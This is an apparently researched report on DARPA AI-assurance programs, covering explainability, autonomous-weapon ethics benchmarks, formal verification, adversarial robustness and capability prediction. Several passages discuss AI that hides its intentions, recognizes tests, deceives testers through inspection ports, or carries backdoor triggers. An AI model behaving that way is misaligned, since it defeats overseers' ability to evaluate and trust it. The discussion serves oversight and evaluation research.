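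The trade-off between explainability and accuracy mattered less than DARPA had expected. One Berkeley technique compares the part of a picture behind a model's answer with the evidence the model relied on in training, and changes the answer if they don't match. It raised accuracy modestly, from 87.5% to 88.9% in identifying similar-looking aircraft and from 82.3% to 85.0% in identifying birds.

### Explanations that ignore the model

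An explanation can be clear, popular and wrong about the model. The classic demonstration is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They reasoned that a heat map that reflects what a model has learned should change if that learning is erased, so they replaced a trained network's internal settings with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the map each time. They also trained networks on pictures with scrambled labels, so that the networks could only memorize the answers, and compared their maps with those from properly trained networks.

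Two well-known methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps hardly changed even when the network was entirely random. Both methods behaved much like an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using any model. People can find such maps convincing because an outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird". Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each pixel, and ordinary GradCAM both passed.

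Adebayo and colleagues did not test RISE, but Petsiuk and colleagues had already considered the same problem. They argued that comparing a map with what humans consider important cannot show whether the map is right, because a model might detect cows from the grass around them. They instead blacked out pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the model's score fell. RISE did better than GradCAM on this test. They acknowledged that blacking out or adding pieces of a picture can create false clues, such as an oval patch that the model mistakes for a balloon.

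David Jensen, a member of the program's Charles River team, took this criticism further in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019). He and his colleagues collected 46 claims that other researchers had made about game-playing agents on the basis of saliency maps, and found that only three had any further experimental support. They then tested some typical claims themselves. In the game *Breakout*, saliency maps often highlight the area around a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When they moved the tunnel sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow. They concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers must then test by experiment.

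Druce and colleagues could not get their software to produce sensible explanations of an agent that played *Amidar*, an old maze game. They spent a long time looking for a bug, but the fault was in the agent. It had memorized good moves for familiar positions, so there was no reasoning behind them for any method to explain. Its score plummeted after trivial changes to the game, even when they removed all the enemies. They compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and has no idea what would happen in a different play. This was arguably one of the program's most useful results for assurance, because trying to explain the agent exposed a weakness that was not apparent from its high scores.

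*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the sanity checks, showing that their results depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks specially designed to have several objects in each image. So a method that fails the original checks may still be suitable for some uses. But it still seems unwise to rely on a map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one.

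None of XAI's own categories of measurement directly tests whether an explanation matches what the model computed. Gunning and Aha list them as the model's accuracy, the quality of the explanation, user satisfaction, the user's understanding, task performance and appropriate trust. Some would catch a bad mismatch indirectly, since users given false explanations should predict the system's behavior poorly. But a team could score well on user satisfaction with an explanation method that did little more than detect edges.

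### From XAI to current interpretability research

Most XAI work is now mainly of historical interest. XAI teams studied image classifiers and game-playing agents, and they wanted to know whether explanations helped people use those systems. Much of the interpretability research of 2025 and 2026 studies large language models and is meant for researchers and auditors who want to know whether a model is safe. Researchers look for features inside the network that correspond to concepts, then strengthen or suppress them to see whether the model's behavior changes. Anthropic's experiment on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was meant to find out whether the model's good behavior was genuine.

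The newer work is based only partly on XAI. Raytheon BBN's team, which included researchers from MIT, matched individual neurons in an image network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its system could then report that an object was a bicycle because it had both. This method resembles the later search for features in language models, but it drew on a 2015 paper that predates the program. DARPA seems to have funded some of the early research in this area, but not the work that started it.

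Carnegie Mellon University's team did the work closest to today's concerns about sleeper agents. It built a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which give wrong answers when a hidden trigger appears in the picture. According to Turek, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. The team also found that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger to exploit such a model, so people other than the original saboteur could do it.

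The influence is more direct in computer vision. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of ways to explain object detectors, still describes RISE. The sanity checks are also still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomizes its new model to confirm that the model's heat maps change.

### Did DARPA create a research field?

Research on explainable AI predates DARPA's program, which began work in 2017. Several of the main ideas already existed, including the three that Gunning and Aha name as inspirations: pictures of what a network's layers detect, readable lists of rules, and programs that probe a black box from outside. The most influential criticism came from outside the program. Interest was growing quickly anyway, and nobody can say how much of the later boom would have happened without DARPA's money.

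DARPA was able to bring people together on a scale that few other funders would have attempted. Machine learning researchers had often judged explanations by whether they looked right. XAI made them work with psychologists and test their methods on thousands of people, and the Oregon State and Charles River teams changed their approach because of what they saw. Testing with users did not spread as far as the program's leaders had hoped. Rong, Seidel and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 papers a year after XAI ended and found that user evaluations were still sparse. DARPA also collected the teams' code and papers in a public toolkit, which is only the first step in handing over the work.

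This is encouraging for alignment, which also has useful ideas already and only a few, scattered researchers. But XAI's leaders had built the program to help users of systems that were merely hard to understand, without considering alignment in today's sense. Looking back in 2021, they treated fears of an AI catastrophe as a remote curiosity. A model that hid its intentions could still give explanations that users found clear, satisfying and trustworthy. An alignment program would therefore also have to test, from its first phase, whether explanations were faithful to the model.

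## How does ASIMOV try to measure ethical behavior in autonomous weapons?

ASIMOV is a DARPA program that tries to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it. DARPA called for proposals in January 2024 and hired seven teams later that year. Several of them have since published ways to turn ethical principles into scores, and one found that a simulated drone completed its missions but failed to hold back near civilians. Nothing they have published shows that a weapon that scores well will behave well in combat.

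XAI tested whether people understood a machine, whereas ASIMOV tests what the machine does. The name stands for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, and it honors Isaac Asimov, whose stories explored how simple rules for robots can go wrong. (A separate set of robot-safety tests, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), uses the same name.)

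Under DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), teams build tests for the Department's own testers, who evaluate equipment before the military relies on it. The teams do not build weapons or the software that controls them, and they do not write policy or a formal standard. DARPA wants to give the testers a common language like technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s for how mature a technology is. With "autonomy readiness levels", a tester could report that a drone is at level 5 for one principle and level 8 for another.

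DARPA chose lethal autonomous weapons because it considers them the hardest case. But Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people do not agree on which weapons count as autonomous.

### From principles to measurements

The process starts with "military operational values", which DARPA defines as the principles, standards or qualities that guide military personnel in operations. In practice these are the laws of war, the rules of engagement, the commander's intent, and the Department's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

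Each team breaks these principles down into smaller parts. "Responsible" might lead to "exercise care", then to a particular behavior, and finally to "observables", which are things software can record. DARPA's examples include recognizing a target, noticing a no-strike zone, estimating collateral damage and being able to disengage.

Some observables have to come from inside the weapon's software, through access points that DARPA calls "test ports". Suppose a drone holds its fire near a school. It may have recognized the school or lost sight of the target, and only the internal record will show which. DARPA therefore told the teams to try their benchmarks on software whose workings are open to inspection.

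Some principles are hard to test this way because a simulated flight can't show how developers built the system. DARPA's example for "equitable" is that developers took deliberate steps to reduce bias, and its example for "traceable" is that they used methods others can audit. The boundaries between principles are also unclear, so two competent teams could easily break the same five principles into different tests. DARPA lists the ability to shut down a misbehaving system under "reliable", while *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) puts it under "governable".

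Next, software generates many versions of a scenario, with simulated camera, infrared, laser and radar data. In later, harder versions, communications may fail, the rules of engagement may change, or an enemy may abuse the law's protection by pretending to surrender.

The program has two phases of twelve months each, and the second is optional. A government team judges the benchmarks on three measures:

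| Measure | What it captures | Phase 1 goal | Phase 2 goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios the benchmark can score accurately | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials that give the correct level despite small changes | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far the team can cut the number of inputs without losing much coverage | None | Undecided |

A benchmark that originally needed 100 inputs and could manage with 40 would have a compactness of 2.5.

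DARPA defines repeatability as the share of trials that return the correct level, but its worked example counts trials that return the *same* level, 30 out of 50. A benchmark that gave every weapon a 5 would score perfectly by the example's method. Applying the definition requires knowing the correct level independently of the benchmark, and DARPA does not explain how to determine it.

### A truck beside a clinic

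Suppose a drone is following a truck loaded with rockets through a town, and the truck stops beside a clinic. The commander wants the truck destroyed before it reaches its launch site, but the rules of engagement forbid any strike that would damage a medical building. The right decision may change within minutes, because the likely harm depends on where the truck is and what is near it. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes this difficulty in an Australian case study.

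A test team could narrow "responsible" to "exercise care", and then to the behavior "hold fire when a strike would damage a protected site". It might check whether the drone recognizes the clinic, estimates that the blast would reach it, and holds fire. The simulator would vary the dust in the air, the number of people outside, and the time before the truck drives off.

Diller and colleagues, whose team includes the software company Kitware, have published a detailed way to score such a test. Each observable gets a difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the conditions in the scene. The scene is only as difficult as its easiest condition. In their example, a drone looks for vehicles from 3,000 meters, in fog and light rain, five hours from solar noon. The light rain rates 20, so the scene rates 20. This rule is meant to be cautious, since success in light rain does not show that the drone could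 cope with a storm.

In each run, the drone earns the difficulty rating of every observable it passes. Its score for the behavior is the lowest of those ratings. A separate "confidence" figure gives the share of observables it passed. With invented difficulties, two drones at the clinic might compare like this:

| Observable | Difficulty | Careful drone | Reckless drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the clinic | 50 | Pass | Pass |
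| Estimates that the blast would reach it | 70 | Pass | Pass |
| Holds fire | 30 | Pass | Fail |
| **Score** | | 30 | 50 |
| **Confidence** | | 100% | 67% |

The reckless drone gets the higher score even though it detects the clinic, predicts the damage and fires anyway. The calculation leaves out failed observables, and this drone failed the easiest one. In Diller and colleagues' worked example, an agent likewise scores 30 when it passes every item and 50 when it fails one. They chose this rule to keep successes and failures separate. A tester who reads the numbers for both will notice the problem, but a commander who sees only the score could pick the wrong drone.

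The Lockheed Martin team's scheme handles this better. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, assigns level 0 to any illegal use and level 1 to minimal legal compliance, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers mark improvements over that minimum, and letters mark conduct that goes beyond the law. If the strike beside the clinic was illegal, the reckless drone would get 0 however well it recognized clinics. If the strike was legal but the careful drone waited for the truck to move away, it might get an A, the letter for deliberately reducing civilian harm. In the paper's own, very similar example, a drone finds an enemy convoy in an approved strike zone, but a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi surround it.

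### Seven teams and their advisers

DARPA (2024) announced ASIMOV awards to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. CoVar's contract was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). DARPA's budget request listed $5 million for the program in 2024 and $22 million in 2025, according to The New Republic.

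Lockheed Martin works with roboticists at Georgia Tech and Penn State. Their method resembles an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from the claim that the weapon acts ethically and splits this into smaller claims until observable evidence can support each one. The final level depends on the difficulty of the task, the weapon's behavior in simulation, and its design and testing records. Those records offer a way to judge "equitable" and "traceable", which cannot be judged from simulated flights.

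CoVar promises a "mathematics of ethics". It represents scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts and calculates difficulty ratings from them (Oxford, *DARPA's ASIMOV seeks to develop Ethical Standards for Autonomous Systems*, 2025). CoVar and Kitware both use simulation software from Duality AI (Military Embedded Systems, *Duality AI Partners with Two Teams, CoVar and Kitware, on DARPA Program*, 2025). Sharing a simulator should make their results easier to compare, but a flaw in it could mislead both teams.

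Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) focus on finding tests that show when a system's ethical behavior shifts. According to Saab, their software does this by changing a scenario in small steps. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li et al., 2026) presents a method for choosing those tests when each one is expensive. One statistical model predicts measurable outcomes, such as fire damage, from the details of a scenario. A second model learns how much a particular person cares about each outcome from that person's judgments of which of two results is better. The program then picks the next scenario based on how much both models would learn from it and how strongly it matches that person's concerns.

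GPT-4o, a language model, stood in for the person to save time, with written instructions about what to value. The method found up to twice as many of the best test cases as competing methods. The tests involved power grids, a firefighting drone and traffic routes, but no weapons.

The University of New South Wales works with Arizona State University, according to *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025). Three of its researchers have studied how to combine several ethical measurements into one. RTX has revealed less about its method. Peggy Wu, a scientist at RTX, told The New Republic that a first step would be for a machine to recognize that it could have acted differently, and that the number of calculations grows very quickly.

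DARPA also planned to recruit, separately from the teams, a group of advisers on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI). Their job is to check that the test conditions and simulated scenes make sense to a human, advise the teams, help break down the military values, and review how the tested software behaved. They also have a say in defining compactness, but otherwise DARPA promises only to review their input. When DARPA announced the awards, it described the advisers as a diverse group but did not name them. A second panel, of outside technical experts, comments on the simulations and algorithms.

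### Results so far

Diller and colleagues reported the most relevant experiment. They broke the five principles into 43 attributes, 121 behaviors and 135 observables, and tested a simulated quadcopter that finds and marks military targets, such as a mobile radar. They ran the simulation in 215 different setups, with varying numbers of civilians at varying distances. The quadcopter was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to civilians, even in the easy scenarios. They concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

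The drone's listed conditions for engaging a target were a confident detection, views from several angles and a consistent label from one frame to the next. None of these involves bystanders, so the failure was predictable from the list. The experiment still shows why the measurement is worthwhile, because the drone would have scored highly on a test of mission success alone.

DARPA has published much less than the teams have. CoVar's contract dates from October 2024, so its two years would have ended around October 2026. In January 2026, after the first phase should have finished, DARPA's *ASIMOV* page still described the ELSI group in the future tense and listed no results for coverage or repeatability. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any benchmark met DARPA's goals.

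There is also some doubt about which of the available papers belong to the program. The Kitware and Saab teams thank DARPA in their papers without naming ASIMOV, although the subjects fit it closely. DARPA warned in its call for proposals that teams would probably need its permission to publish, but it later promised that the work would be public and the tools open to all.

### Can ethical difficulty go on a scale?

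Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thinks trying to measure ethics in this way is a mistake. He told The New Republic that ethics is not quantitative, and that people build moral character over a lifetime by making some bad decisions and learning from them. This would be a powerful objection to a program that tried to give weapons a conscience, but ASIMOV has the less ambitious aim of measuring their behavior. A tester can count how often a drone holds fire beside a clinic without assuming that the drone has moral character.

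In Diller and colleagues' example, "ethical difficulty" rises with rain, fog, altitude and the hours from solar noon. These conditions make a vehicle harder to see, but they do not make the decision about it harder. If a truck with rockets that will kill people tomorrow were parked beside a wall with patients behind it, deciding whether to strike would be very hard even in bright sunshine. Their experiment did vary the number and distance of civilians, which is closer to a moral difficulty. DARPA wanted to measure ethical reasoning separately from skill at recognizing objects, but the published example mixes the two.

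Combining several ratings causes more trouble. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025), from research at the University of New South Wales under a Department subcontract, gives an example with two hypothetical scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. Each scenario gets an average rating for force protection, meaning the military benefit of engaging, and for proportionality, where a higher rating means an attack is more likely to be permissible. Scenario 1 rates 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and Scenario 2 rates 8 and 10.

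One method gives force protection a weight of 0.54 and proportionality 0.46. Scenario 1 then scores 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94 and Scenario 2 scores 8.92, so the weapon looks better suited to Scenario 1. Another method uses the same simulated results but sets the weights at 0.07 and 0.93. The scores become 4.77 and 9.86, which reverses the ranking.

The second method gives proportionality a weight of 0.93 because the simulation differed more from an expert's expectations on proportionality than on force protection, not because the expert thought proportionality more important. Akay and colleagues also suggest that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario, because they do not help to tell the scenarios apart. That is sensible for ranking options, but if every option kills many people, the commander may need to reject them all. The paper partly guards against this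 by having humans approve the measurements beforehand and choose the final course of action. It also assumes that somebody has already found good measurements, which is the main problem ASIMOV set out to solve.

Pass-or-fail tests of particular behaviors and a rough ordering of scenarios seem achievable, but a single readiness number is much harder to defend. DARPA has never claimed that success is likely. "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible," said T. J. Klausutis, the program manager, in DARPA's announcement. He called the work "wildly aspirational" and did not expect to solve everything in its initial stages. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics. A clear failure would therefore also be useful, provided that DARPA published it.

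### Whose values does it measure?

ASIMOV measures whether a weapon follows the values that the Department has already adopted, so a weapon could score well while carrying out a commander's orders in an unjust war. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that pacifists would reject the exercise, and they use international law as a base because so many countries have accepted it. They also reserve an optional letter for whether the war itself is just. Parashar and colleagues take no position on which ethical criteria are right. When they tested their method with two imaginary users, one who cared about neglected districts and one who cared about cost, the best power grids it found for each were very different.

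Diller and colleagues let the user decide how much each condition adds to the difficulty. Different missions probably need that flexibility, but two commands could then give the same drone different levels, and DARPA would lose the common language it wanted.

Critics also object to arms manufacturers doing some of the measuring. A philosopher on a rejected team told The New Republic that DARPA paying Raytheon, a weapons maker that is now part of RTX, to work out the ethics of weapons sounded like a satirical headline. Asked whether contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, Asaro said they do so anyway. The worry is reasonable, because three of the seven winners are arms manufacturers. But a government team is supposed to evaluate every benchmark, and a university leads one of the winning teams. The magazine also said that DARPA's decision to split the money among several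 teams was a possible sign that it considers the research a dead end. That is weak evidence, because DARPA often funds competing teams and drops some of them later.

### Does a good score predict conduct in combat?

DARPA accepts that simulated data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors pick up, and it planned to collect field data in the second phase to correct the simulations. Those data would show whether a simulated clinic looks like a real one through the drone's camera, but not whether drones with higher scores behave better in the field. Testing that would mean scoring several drones, sending them on live exercises and comparing the results, which the call for proposals does not require.

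The simulation leaves out some dangers. Diller and colleagues mention that a physical kill switch could fail and that someone could tamper with the weapon. Enemies will also adapt. If they learn that drones hold fire beside clinics, they will park more trucks there, and the drones will no longer face the mix of situations they were tested on. Soldiers may change their behavior too. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher who applied for the contract, fears that they will justify a killing by saying the computer told them to do it. An official readiness level could make that excuse more convincing.

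For now, a bad score is more informative than a good one, because a good score shows only that a drone avoided the mistakes somebody thought to simulate. If a drone marks targets beside civilians in an easy simulation, the Department has good reason to keep it away from towns.

### Alignment problems outside the program

ASIMOV accounts for deception by enemies, but not for the possibility that the weapon itself deceives its testers. Its test ports work well for a drone like Diller and colleagues' quadcopter, which follows a few written rules. If a large language model controlled the weapon, the port might supply a written explanation that had little to do with the model's actual reasons, whether by accident or through deception.

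The tests also assume that the system behaves the same way throughout. Parashar and colleagues state this as a condition of their method, and a model that can recognize a test would violate it.

Researchers can also learn little from ASIMOV about how a system comes to have the wrong goal or how to correct it, because DARPA would not pay the teams to develop the systems they test. The benchmarks might not detect the wrong goal either. For example, a drone that had learned to avoid red crosses instead of medical buildings would pass every clinic test as long as the clinic displayed a red cross.

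## What have DARPA's other programs shown about testing and verifying AI?

DARPA's strongest result in this area concerns ordinary software. Its HACMS program (2012 to 2017) proved that parts of an aircraft's code were free of certain weaknesses, and professional hackers then failed to break those parts. Neural networks are much harder to prove things about, because nobody can write down exactly what they should do with every possible input. DARPA has since funded other kinds of evidence, including safety monitors, tests under attack and mathematical predictions of a model's abilities. Experiments on large language models from two of the later programs, AI Quantified and In the Moment, show that a model's answers often depend on the wording of the question and that people can steer its decisions toward their own values, but they do not guarantee how a model will behave.

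### What the HACMS proofs covered

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) tested whether formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification, could protect real vehicles from hackers. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), DARPA began by giving a team of professional hackers six weeks with a hobbyist's quadcopter and all its documents and source code. The hackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, ordered it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that within an hour the hackers also got into Boeing's Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

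The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved that the new version was memory-safe, which rules out many attacks that trick a program into reading or overwriting the wrong part of its memory. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and would eventually act on every proper message it received. An enemy could still keep messages from arriving by jamming the radio, which no proof about the software can prevent.

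Proofs about a whole aircraft would be unmanageable if engineers had to write them in one piece, so the team gave each component a contract. The contract states what the component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. A tool then checks whether the components' guarantees together imply the guarantee the engineers want for the aircraft. On Little Bird, for example, a ground station might have permission to point the camera but not to change the route, and Cofer and colleagues used the tool to check that the helicopter would enforce that limit. The result holds only if the smallest components meet their contracts, which engineers have to establish separately, sometimes by testing.

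Some of the old software stayed, including the camera program, which ran on ordinary Linux. seL4, a small operating system core with its own mathematical proof, kept Linux in a section of the computer separate from everything important. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that this separation is why the hackers in the 2017 flight test could not get out of that section, even though they could run any code there. DARPA later invited anyone at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, to try to take over the quadcopter, and no one succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

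These proofs rest on assumptions that are important for AI, including that the hardware works correctly and that anyone with valid credentials may give any command, even one that crashes the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues made the second assumption deliberately, because they did not think engineers should decide in advance what a legitimate military user may do. But someone who stole an operator's credentials could therefore fly the helicopter into a hillside without violating anything the team had proved.

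### What a learned component leaves uncovered

Assured Autonomy, whose contracts date from about 2018, aimed to provide similar assurance for vehicles that contain neural networks. According to DARPA, existing safety standards assume that a system stops learning once it enters service. DARPA therefore sought "continual assurance", evidence of safety that engineers keep up to date while the system operates. A team that included Collins Aerospace and Stanford University combined HACMS-style contracts with new ways to prove properties of the networks and with monitors that watch the networks in use.

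An experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft along taxiways shows why neural networks are hard to verify. A camera photographs the taxiway, a 24-layer network named TaxiNet estimates how far the plane is from the center line, and a controller steers accordingly. Engineers can easily write a contract requiring the controller, given the correct position, to steer the plane back toward the line. A contract for TaxiNet would have to define the right answer for every possible picture of a taxiway, in all kinds of light and with any pattern of skid marks, and nobody has such a definition.

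Engineers can still prove more modest properties of a network, such as that its output always stays within a certain range. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that such a proof doesn't make the plane safe. If TaxiNet always reported that the plane was near the center line, its output would always be in the safe range, but the plane could still roll onto the grass.

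The paper avoids this problem by leaving the network out of the proof. It uses the controller and a simplified model of how the plane moves to derive a condition on the network's estimates. If the estimates meet that condition, the plane stays on the taxiway. Someone still has to check whether they do, either by testing the network beforehand or by monitoring it in use.

Testing found problems in the Boeing system. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used software to search for conditions in which the plane would stray from the line. In some of them, it left the runway. They traced the causes, retrained the network using what they had learned, and eliminated several of the failures. The retrained system was better, but even if the software found no more failures, some could remain in conditions it did not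 test.

Monitoring does not require understanding the network. A monitor watches a complicated controller and takes over when it is about to do something unsafe. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until someone can prove the properties of neural controllers. Its best example is a system without machine learning that F-16 fighters have carried since 2014. The system pulls the plane up when it is about to hit the ground, waiting until after a human pilot would have acted. By 2023 it had been credited with saving 13 pilots. It works because everyone agrees on what the danger is, and because climbing is nearly always a safe response.

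When danger is less clear-cut, a monitor can estimate how likely it is that a system is still working well. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes such running estimates and a trial of them on an aircraft platform with a neural network. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), which Assured Autonomy funded, applies related ideas to single components and to qualities other than safety. These estimates can update the argument in an assurance case as conditions change. But each one comes from a statistical model that could itself be wrong, and the 2020 paper left checking its own measures to future work.

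### What 300 clean tests can guarantee

Without a proof, a buyer has to rely on trials. Suppose a drone must tell ambulances from military trucks, and it gets 300 independent trials right out of 300. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run of *n* trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A drone that fails 1% of the time or more would therefore pass all 300 trials at most about one time in twenty. Statisticians say that the testers have shown, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after *n* clean trials is

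1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A buyer who wants a limit of one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean trials.

This is a real guarantee, but it covers only the conditions of the trials. Suppose the testers flew all 300 in clear weather, where the drone never fails, but it misidentifies 20% of vehicles in fog. If 30% of its missions take place in fog, its failure rate in service is 0.3 × 20% = 6%, six times the limit. More trials of the same kind make the guarantee look better without making it any truer:

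| Clean trials, all in clear weather | Upper limit from the formula | Failure rate in service |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 6% |

If 90 of the 300 trials had taken place in fog, the same proportion as in the missions, the chance of missing the problem would have been 0.8⁹⁰, or about two in a billion. But to design such a test, the testers have to know that fog matters and how common it will be. The drone also has to stay the same, because if its maker retrains the network after the trials, the 300 successes will have come from a different system.

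This remedy fails for a language model that recognizes tests, because testers can sample only its behavior under test. A related problem is that an enemy who finds a weakness can make the rare condition that triggers it happen every time.

### Resisting deliberate attack

DARPA announced GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, in 2019. DARPA (2019) illustrated the problem with the example of a stop sign that researchers had altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit, though a human driver would have had no trouble with it. Engineers had designed existing defenses against particular known attacks, and GARD aimed for defenses that would work against broad classes of attack. This was ambitious because, according to DARPA's *GARD*, attacks were beating stronger and stronger defenses while requiring less and less knowledge of the system.

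GARD's best-documented product is Armory, a platform on which researchers test a defense against known attacks and then change the scenario to see whether it still holds (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses a software library that predates GARD and that the program improved. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that these tools later went to the Department's AI office.

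A shared platform is valuable because researchers who invent a defense tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. But passing every test on Armory shows only that a defense withstands known attacks, which is the limitation DARPA wanted to overcome. HACMS could do better because a proof of memory safety covers every attack that exploits a memory error, including those nobody has thought of. Memory errors can be defined precisely, but GARD had no equivalent definition because "a change to the picture that wouldn't fool a person" depends on human eyesight.

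A newer program, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), studies what laboratory tests leave out. Researchers have mostly tried attacks on AI in simulations or controlled physical settings, and DARPA acknowledges that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The program's manager, Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that the military has no well-developed way to check AI systems it has already deployed. He is also interested in how an enemy might combine several kinds of attack, which tests of one method at a time would miss.

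Under SABER, DARPA plans to build an exemplary red team, a group that attacks a system on behalf of its owner, with the tools and skills to test military AI in realistic conditions. Of these programs, SABER comes closest to the equipment soldiers use. Outsiders may also learn the least from it, because a list of working attacks on American weapons would be very useful to an enemy.

### Predicting what a model can do

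AI Quantified (AIQ) addresses the problem of the 300 trials. Its premise is that mathematics can show how far a test result carries over to untested situations. DARPA called for proposals in June 2024 and planned two 18-month phases, starting in January 2025. The program's manager, Patrick Shafto, wrote in the abstract of a 2026 keynote, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, that there is currently "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

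DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the problem into three levels. At the lowest level, researchers use a model's results on some questions to predict its results on similar ones. At the middle level, they try to predict its results on a whole class of problems, including ones that combine several skills. At the highest level, they start with the problems and work out which model design would suit them. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available models, would be better at logical reasoning.

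Some teams develop the theories and others test them, and no organization may do both. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the company's $3.7 million contract to build the testing software. The software will compare the theorists' predictions with what full-scale models do and generate unusually hard questions from outside the areas the models cover. This arrangement is better than the one in XAI, where every team worked on its own problem. DARPA's target at the lowest level is a prediction within 5% of the true test score.

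DARPA's *AIQ* warns that a model may change its answer even after a simple rewording of the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), partly funded by AIQ, measured how often this happens. The researchers used a language model to write several paraphrases of each question, covering facts and mathematics, and automatic checks to discard any that changed the meaning. Human judges reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions and found that 92% to 98% had the same meaning, depending on the data set. The researchers then put the questions to 13 models, with the usual randomness in their answers switched off.

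Average accuracy usually fell by no more than about five percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. For up to about 23% of questions, the model's grade on the original wording differed from its usual grade on the paraphrases, and up to 47% of questions received at least two different grades across all the wordings. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, and newer models may be steadier. But the paraphrases were polite and careful, and real users write worse questions.

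These results also suggest that DARPA's 5% target is too easy. On one set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, the older model GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% when Faghih and colleagues took its most frequent grade across all the wordings. A theory that predicted no change would have met the target. Yet the grade changed on about 16% of the questions, and the changes mostly cancelled out. That does not help an officer who asks one question once. AIQ could ask its theorists to predict the share of questions a model gets right in every wording, which Faghih and colleagues call its reliable capability.

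### Matching the decisions of trusted medics

DARPA's In the Moment program studies decisions with no agreed right answer. It began with battlefield triage, in which a medic decides whom to treat first. DARPA hired some teams to measure how individual experts make such decisions and others to build software that decides the same way (DARPA, 2023). The aim is trust, which Turek (2024) defines for this purpose as a person's willingness to hand a difficult decision to an algorithm.

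Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote triage scenarios in which each possible answer reflects a particular value, such as fairness or sticking to protocol. They then steered several open language models toward one value or another with written instructions, without retraining. A follow-up system, *ALIGN* (2025), uses the same scenarios. In one, the more seriously injured of two patients is a thief. Without special instructions, the model treats the thief first because of those injuries. A model instructed to give weight to what people deserve might treat the other patient first.

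The program's evaluation team tested whether people trust software that decides as they do. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, describes a study of 64 military participants, most of them combat medics. Each answered dilemmas that measured, among other things, how much they favored their own unit and valued their own safety. They then saw decisions from software that matched them well, software that matched them badly and an unadjusted model, and rated their trust in each.

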